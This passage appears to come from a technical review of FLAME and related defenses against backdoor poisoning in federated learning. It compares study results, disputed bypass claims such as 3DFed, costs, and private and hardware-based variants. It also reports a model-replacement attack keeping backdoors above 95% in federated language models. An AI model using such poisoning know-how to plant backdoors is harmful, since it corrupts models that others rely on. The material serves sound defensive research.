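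Backdoor accuracy rose to 15.3% with eight attackers among 20 clients and to 74.9% with nine. Even with rescue and repair, the defense therefore still needs a majority cluster that is mostly honest.

### CLIP-Fed: cleaning the averaged model

CLIP-Fed, a defense by Gai and colleagues, also keeps FLAME's minimum cluster size but compresses the models to fewer dimensions before clustering them. It cleans the averaged model after each round.

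The server has no client data, so it cleans the global model using images that a generative model produces from text descriptions. The server adds noise to the frequencies in each image that a visible trigger would disturb most. CLIP, which was trained on images and text, then guides two rounds of retraining. The first moves the global model's internal features for each class closer to CLIP's. The second trains it to give class probabilities similar to CLIP's. Both rounds should weaken the link between a trigger and the attacker's label, because CLIP never learned that link.

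FLAME already did fairly well on CIFAR-10, so CLIP-Fed's gain there was small. Backdoor accuracy for four attacks was between 2.5% and 4.2% under FLAME and between 0.2% and 2.8% under CLIP-Fed. The largest difference was for BadNets on CIFAR-100, where backdoor accuracy was 38.0% under FLAME and 0.4% under CLIP-Fed.

The benefit of cleaning is clearer in a test with more attackers. That test used BadNets on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others.

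| Malicious clients | No defense | FLAME | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.7% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 89.8% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 97.6% | 10.6% | 4.9% |

FLAME weakens gradually as attackers approach half of the clients, while CLIP-Fed's performance barely changes. The server can clean the averaged model without identifying the attackers, so it matters less if the filter fails. When Gai and colleagues removed one of the two retraining steps at a time, BadNets backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.6% to 6.3% or 7.4%, depending on the step. They did not test clustering alone or retraining alone, so it's unclear how much the majority cluster still contributes. The method also needs a model like CLIP that can already handle the task, which is easier to find for everyday photographs than for IoT traffic.

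Gai and colleagues also tested an attack on particular layers, and FLAME held it to 2.5% on CIFAR-10. But this attack reached only 14.2% without a defense, so the result does not contradict LP's success in Yan and colleagues' tests.

### Language models

None of these four studies measured FLAME on a language model. Dao and colleagues attacked two language models, but without any defense in place. One was an LSTM that predicts the next word on Reddit, with 100 clients per round. The other was ALBERT, a small transformer fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of tweets, with 50 clients per round. With 10% malicious clients, the model-replacement attack kept backdoor accuracy above 95% on both, and accuracy remained above that level for 200 rounds after the attack ended.

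The four studies also leave out adapter fine-tuning, in which clients train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of a large model unchanged. Results for image classifiers may not carry over to it. The server would have to compare the adapters alone, because the frozen parameters would make whole models look nearly identical. The length of FLAME's noise vector also depends on how many parameters receive noise, so for adapters with one hundredth as many parameters, it would be a tenth as long relative to the clipping bound.

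### Two claimed bypasses

Two papers on new attacks claimed to circumvent FLAME, and Nguyen and colleagues responded to both in the extended version of their paper.

The first, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), concerned graph neural networks, which learn from data such as social networks or molecules. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu's group had implemented only FLAME's clustering, without clipping or noise. After the two groups discussed the discrepancy, Xu and colleagues revised their claim in a later version.

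The correction was justified, since a test of the filter alone cannot show that an attack defeats the full defense. But the correction doesn't show that the full defense would have stopped the attack, and Nguyen and colleagues' account of the exchange includes no test of whether it would have. The original result is still relevant to the clustering, and FLAME's designers had themselves found an attack that got every malicious client past the filter.

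The other dispute is still open. Li, Ye and colleagues (2023) claim in *3DFed* that their attack evades FLAME, DeepSight, FoolsGold and other leading defenses, and they report a backdoor accuracy of 99.89% against FLAME on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues reject this claim, based on a replication and an argument about the attack's design.

They argue that 3DFed accounts for FLAME's clipping but ignores its clustering and noise. They add that no single setting is likely to keep poisoned updates below a clipping bound that the server recalculates every round. This argument is not decisive. The 3DFed paper describes the attack as adapting its settings from round to round, which would answer the second point if the adaptation covers the setting that keeps updates below the bound. An attack can also survive noise it was not designed to handle, and at FLAME's settings the noise in any one direction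 is small compared with what a group of attackers can contribute.

The replication is better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues ran the 3DFed designers' published code in the same experimental setup. On CIFAR-10, they reported backdoor accuracy of 53.9% at epoch 200 and 9.9% from epoch 400. On MNIST, it rose from 19.1% to 29.2%. They conclude that FLAME effectively mitigates the attack on every dataset in the *3DFed* experiments.

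For CIFAR-10, the later figure of 9.9% supports them. If the test includes images that already belong to the attacker's target class, a clean model scores about 10% on a ten-class task, so the backdoor was gone. But at epoch 200 the backdoor still worked on more than half of the test inputs. A defense that repels an attack should have prevented this, because anyone who used the model at that stage would have been exposed.

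The MNIST figures do not support the conclusion that FLAME repels 3DFed. MNIST also has ten classes, so 19.1% is about twice what a clean model would score, and 29.2% is about three times. If the test leaves out images of the target class, a clean model would score close to zero, and the gap would be larger. The figure was also rising, so the backdoor was getting stronger while FLAME was running. The replication does show that FLAME limits 3DFed considerably and that 99.89% is not what one should generally expect.

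Nguyen and colleagues also allege that these attack papers report handpicked results. A failed replication alone cannot establish that, since the two groups may have implemented FLAME differently or measured at different points in training. Dao and colleagues found an error in the 3DFed code that significantly weakened its version of DeepSight. This gives some reason to doubt the code's implementations of other defenses, although Dao and colleagues report no such error in its version of FLAME.

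### Why the studies disagree

The results of Dao and colleagues conflict most sharply with those of Abacha and colleagues. Both groups trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, split the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and had attackers poison about 30% of their data. Yet FLAME's filter rejected 11.5% of the attackers that used a fixed trigger in the first study and 99.8% in the second.

Several differences between the studies could account for this, but some of them have at least partial tests with FLAME:

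| Difference | Test with FLAME | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | Yan and colleagues | On CIFAR-10, BadNets and A3FL rise from under 5% to at least 79%; on CIFAR-100, almost no change |
| Data split | Abacha and colleagues | On CIFAR-10, the average rises from 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Share of attackers, 20% to 40% | Gai and colleagues | BadNets rises from 5.2% to 10.6% |
| Type of attack | Yan and colleagues | On IID data, LP stays above 80%, the others below 5% |
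| Network architecture | Yan and colleagues | Similar pattern for ResNet-18 and VGG-19 |

The data split matters, but it can't fully explain the different results. Abacha and colleagues found that it made little difference in their setup. Gai and colleagues measured 3.6% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a strongly non-IID split, while Yan and colleagues measured 93.4% with a milder one. The two groups also disagree about which dataset is harder for FLAME. On CIFAR-100, Gai and colleagues measured 38.0% and Yan and colleagues measured 0.6%.

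None of the four studies varied the amount of data per client while running FLAME. Each client has about 2,500 CIFAR-10 images when there are 20 clients, but only about 500 when there are 100. Updates from small datasets vary more by chance, so honest clients may be harder to group. The two studies in which FLAME did worst both had 100 clients, with ten participating per round.

The attackers' training also differed. Abacha and colleagues had attackers make five passes over their data and honest clients two. Longer training on poisoned data tends to widen the angle between the attackers' models and the honest ones, which FLAME's filter is meant to detect. The stage of training may matter too. Dao and colleagues started their attacks on a model that had already converged, when honest updates have little in common, while Abacha and colleagues trained for only 100 rounds.

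Differences in the code are just as hard to rule out. Implementations of FLAME can differ in whether they compare whole models or updates and in their HDBSCAN settings, but none of the four groups tested such versions against each other. None of them ran the same attack with and without clipping and noise either, which would show whether FLAME as a whole or only its filter failed when backdoor accuracy was high.

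## Costs in accuracy, training time and computation

FLAME can exclude benign clients even in rounds without attackers. *FLGUARD* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), the early version of the FLAME paper, states that HDBSCAN can avoid these false positives by placing all clients in a single cluster, but this hardly ever happens with FLAME's settings.

In the final paper's one experiment without attackers, Nguyen and colleagues trained models for six types of IoT device, starting from random parameters. They counted the extra rounds FLAME needed to reach 99% of the main-task accuracy achieved without a defense. The average was 1.67 rounds and the maximum was 4.

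This is a narrow test. The paper does not say how many rounds training took without FLAME, so we can't tell how large an increase the four extra rounds are in relative terms. IoT traffic is also an easy task, on which the undefended model reaches 100% accuracy in the paper's main experiments. All clients in a run have traffic from the same type of device, so their updates are probably more alike than those of Reddit users. The test does show that a model can learn from scratch under the full defense, at least on this task.

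Training is likely to slow somewhat. If the server averages 51 updates instead of 100, the random error in the average is about 1.4 times as large. Clipping also shortens about half of the updates, and the added noise alters the average.

Other groups found high rejection rates without attackers, such as the 39.3% that Dao and colleagues measured on FEMNIST. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) varies the share of malicious clients and scores how well several detectors tell them from honest ones. At the lowest share, FLAME scores 0.57 under each of three attacks, and another detector, BDIndicator, scores 0.95 under each. Neither score changes with the attack, which suggests that the lowest share is zero. If so, and if the score is the fraction of clients classified correctly, FLAME rejected 43% of the honest clients.

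### Accuracy on unusual data

A high rejection rate does little harm if the rejected clients resemble the accepted ones, but it matters more if FLAME keeps rejecting the same kind of client.

Suppose only five of 100 clients have pictures of kangaroos. When the other 95 train, every step slightly lowers the model's output for "kangaroo", because that label is never correct in their data. Averaging in the five clients' updates normally offsets this, but if the filter rejects them round after round, the model gradually stops recognizing kangaroos. The model then fits the five clients' data badly, so their updates stay long while everyone else's get shorter. Even when the filter admits one of the five clients' updates, clipping it to the median length reduces its influence.

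Overall accuracy can hide such a loss, because a drop of D points on a share s of the test data lowers the overall figure by only s · D if accuracy on the rest stays the same. On Reddit, main-task accuracy was 22.7% without an attack or defense and 22.3% under attack with FLAME. The 0.4-point difference could be a uniform loss or a loss of 4 points on a tenth of the text. To tell which, one would have to test the model separately on data from clients that FLAME often rejects.

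There is indirect evidence that rejecting honest clients lowers accuracy. In tests by Abacha and colleagues, returning wrongly suspected clients to the trusted group raised main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points. Dao and colleagues compared simpler defenses on FEMNIST, where each client's data come from one writer. Plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy, clipping alone 73.3%, and Krum, which keeps a single model, 68.2%. FLAME keeps at least half of the models, so discarding the rest should lower its accuracy less than Krum's.

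### The server's work

With n clients, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The dot product of two vectors with p parameters takes p multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), so all the cosine distances together take

p · n(n − 1)/2

multiply-adds. The vector lengths in the formula add only n · p. For clipping and averaging, the server goes through each update once to measure its length and once to scale it and add it to the total, which takes about 2np. The distances therefore need about n/4 times as much arithmetic as clipping and averaging.

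The table assumes four bytes per parameter.

| Clients | Parameters | Multiply-adds for distances | Multiply-adds for clipping and averaging | Stored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 million | 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁹ | 8 GB |
| 1,000 | 20 million | 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 80 GB |
| 100 | 1 billion | 5 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ | 400 GB |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹² | 4 TB |

Ten times as many clients require ten times as much clipping but about a hundred times as much computation for the distances. The clustering itself takes little time because HDBSCAN receives distances that are already computed. In the designers' measurements, it took 0.005 seconds for 100 clients.

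A modern graphics processor can do on the order of 10¹³ multiply-adds per second, so even the arithmetic in the last row would take about a minute. For the Reddit model with 100 clients, computing the distances takes very roughly as much arithmetic as one client does in a single training pass over its own text.

Memory is the greater obstacle. A server that only averages can add each model to a running total and discard it, but FLAME must keep every model until clustering is finished. The models don't all have to be in fast memory, because the server can compute the dot products one slice of the parameters at a time and add the results. FLAME keeps no models between rounds, unlike FedDAB, a defense proposed in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), which stores a short history for each client.

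The designers' measurements with 100 clients only partly match the operation counts. On Reddit, computing the distances took 213 seconds, and clipping and averaging took 39 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the distances took 2.7 seconds and the other steps 5.9 seconds, although the distances need about 25 times as much arithmetic. Many dot products can be computed together as a matrix multiplication, which processors do very efficiently, while clipping mostly involves moving data. The Reddit model is about seven times as large as the CIFAR-10 model, but its distances took 80 times as long, probably because memory handling slowed them down.

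With few clients, the pairwise step adds little time. *MARS* (2025) reports 3.87 seconds per round for FLAME, with a ResNet-18 and 20 clients. DeepSight took 101.69 seconds in the same test, probably because it feeds thousands of random inputs through every client's model. With 30 clients on FEMNIST, Dao and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds for plain averaging, compared with 0.44 for Krum and 0.58 for FoolsGold, which both compare clients in pairs.

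### The conflict with secure aggregation

These defenses assume that the server can read every client's update. Updates can reveal information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular record, so secure aggregation hides them from the server. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each submission then looks random to the server, but the random vectors cancel when the server adds the submissions together.

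The server can compute the average update from the sum, but not the angles between updates. For example, the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1, while two copies of (0.5, 0.5) have a cosine distance of 0, yet both pairs add up to (1, 1). The server cannot use the masked submissions to measure the angles, because the random vectors change the updates' directions. Even if it knew which clients to reject, it could not remove their updates from the sum.

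Clipping and adding noise have a similar problem, because clipping needs the length of each update and FLAME scales the noise to the median of those lengths. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), describes a partial solution called RoFL, in which clients prove cryptographically that their hidden updates do not exceed a length limit. But an update within the limit can still point in a malicious direction.

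### Private FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues use two servers, which might belong to competing companies, to run the filter without revealing the clients' models to either one. A client splits each parameter w into a random number r and the remainder w − r, and sends one to each server. Either number alone reveals nothing about w, but the servers could recover w by combining them, so they must not collude, and they must also follow the protocol.

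The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, since each just adds its own shares. To multiply hidden numbers, they have to exchange data. Divisions, square roots and comparisons need encrypted logic circuits. The distances for the Reddit model require about 10¹¹ multiplications, so this step takes most of the time. These are the times per round in seconds for 100 clients:

| Task | Standard FLAME, total | Private: distances | Private: clipping and averaging | Private: clustering | Private: total |
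|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 252 | 20,560 | 1,267 | 254 | 22,081.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.6 | 2,095 | 220 | 254 | 2,568 |
| IoT traffic | 2.1 | 555 | 68 | 254 | 877 |

A training round on the Reddit dataset takes about six hours, during which the servers exchange about 10 terabytes. Transferring that much data would take more than two hours even at the full speed of the test's 10 Gbit/s local network, and servers at two different companies may well have a slower connection. Each client's traffic triples.

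Nguyen and colleagues consider six hours per round acceptable because phones are often offline, so rounds involve waiting anyway. However, the early version of the paper trains the Reddit model for 5,000 rounds, which would take about three and a half years if run one after another at that rate. The private version is more realistic for small models or for training that needs few rounds.

The private version uses DBSCAN instead of HDBSCAN and adjusts the radius until one cluster has exactly n/2 + 1 members. With 100 clients, it rejects 49 in every round, whether or not anyone attacks. The reported results match this count. Malicious clients made up 20.4% of those rejected on Reddit (10 of 49), 40.8% on CIFAR-10 (20 of 49) and 51.0% on the IoT data (25 of 49). The filter caught every attacker but also rejected 39 of 90 honest clients on Reddit, 29 of 80 on CIFAR-10 and 24 of 75 on the IoT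 data. Main-task accuracy was only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than with the standard version.

Nguyen and colleagues set DBSCAN's minPts parameter to n/2, so in standard DBSCAN a cluster can form only around a client that has about half of all clients within the radius. The private filter then keeps roughly one client and its 50 nearest neighbors, so a chain of intermediate models can't form a majority as it can in the standard version. This may be why the private version removed every poisoned model on CIFAR-10 while the standard version let some through.

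The privacy is incomplete because both servers learn which clients the filter rejected, and one of them sees the averaged model before adding the noise.

### The KIT measurements

Yordanov implemented FLAME with a protocol that also protects against a server that cheats. Each hidden number has an authentication code, so the protocol will almost certainly detect a server that alters its share. The measurements come from a single laptop with a simulated 10 Gbit/s network and do not cover backdoor accuracy. The table shows the results for models with 100,000 parameters.

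| Clients | Cosine similarities | Whole protocol | Data sent for similarities | All data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 s | 6.40 s | 0.32 GB | 0.38 GB |
| 20 | 6.68 s | 13.94 s | 1.28 GB | 1.40 GB |
| 30 | 14.80 s | 24.25 s | 2.88 GB | 3.05 GB |
| 40 | 27.03 s | 38.71 s | 5.12 GB | 5.36 GB |
| 50 | 41.09 s | 55.01 s | 8.00 GB | 8.29 GB |

With 50 clients, computing the pairwise similarities took 75% of the time and 97% of the traffic. Scaling the updates took 0.86 seconds and adding the noise took 0.11 seconds. AlphaFL, a secure-aggregation system that checks only the size of updates, took 8.76 seconds and sent 0.15 GB with 40 clients on the same laptop.

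The traffic for this step grows exactly with n², at 32 bytes per parameter for every ordered pair of clients, including each client paired with itself. The code therefore seems to compute every similarity twice, and computing each one once would roughly halve the traffic.

Yordanov also tried revealing the update lengths and cosine similarities to the servers, so that they could cluster the clients and find the median without encryption. With 50 clients, this saved less than two seconds, because the servers still had to compute the similarities on hidden data. It also exposed how the clients' updates relate to each other, which can reveal whose data is similar. Yordanov concludes that the saving isn't worth the loss of privacy, and suggests comparing only some pairs or some layers instead, but does not test either.

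These times are hard to extend to realistic models. With 300,000 parameters, the laptop could complete the test only for ten clients, and FLAME's image model is nine times larger. The measurements also leave out the demanding phase in which the protocol prepares random data for its multiplications, so they understate the total time a round requires.

### FLAIRS: trusted hardware

*FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) runs FLAME on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, to avoid computing on hidden numbers. The chip provides an enclave, a protected area that the server's other software cannot read. Before sending anything, clients check a signed fingerprint of the chip's configuration, a step called remote attestation. They then encrypt their models for the enclave, which decrypts them and runs the ordinary algorithm.

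The table compares times per round in seconds.

| Task | Clients | Private FLAME | FLAIRS | Standard FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoT traffic | 10 | 108.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| IoT traffic | 50 | 269.35 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| IoT traffic | 100 | 876.96 | 3.04 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 134.93 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 766.12 | 1.51 | 2.62 |

Li and colleagues report that FLAIRS is 289 to 1,340 times as fast as private FLAME. It is 1.7 times as fast as standard FLAME for 50 CIFAR-10 models and somewhat slower on the IoT data. Nearly all of the reported speed-up therefore comes from processing the models unencrypted inside the enclave.

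Li and colleagues also say that their circuit computes the distances in time proportional to the number of clients, n, instead of n², provided the chip has enough parallel stages for all the clients. In their IoT measurements, doubling the number of clients from 50 to 100 made this step take 4.6 times as long, so the time still grew quadratically. They suggest dividing the work among several chips.

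FLAIRS also suggests that FLAME should compare updates rather than whole models. The FLAIRS chip subtracts the global model before computing the distances, and three of the five people who built FLAIRS had worked on FLAME.

FLAIRS protects the clients' models even if the server's operator departs from the protocol, which private FLAME does not, but clients have to trust the chip and the attestation process. Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks and denial of service from their threat model. Excluding physical attacks is a serious limitation if clients distrust the company that runs the server, because that company or its cloud provider has physical access to the chip.
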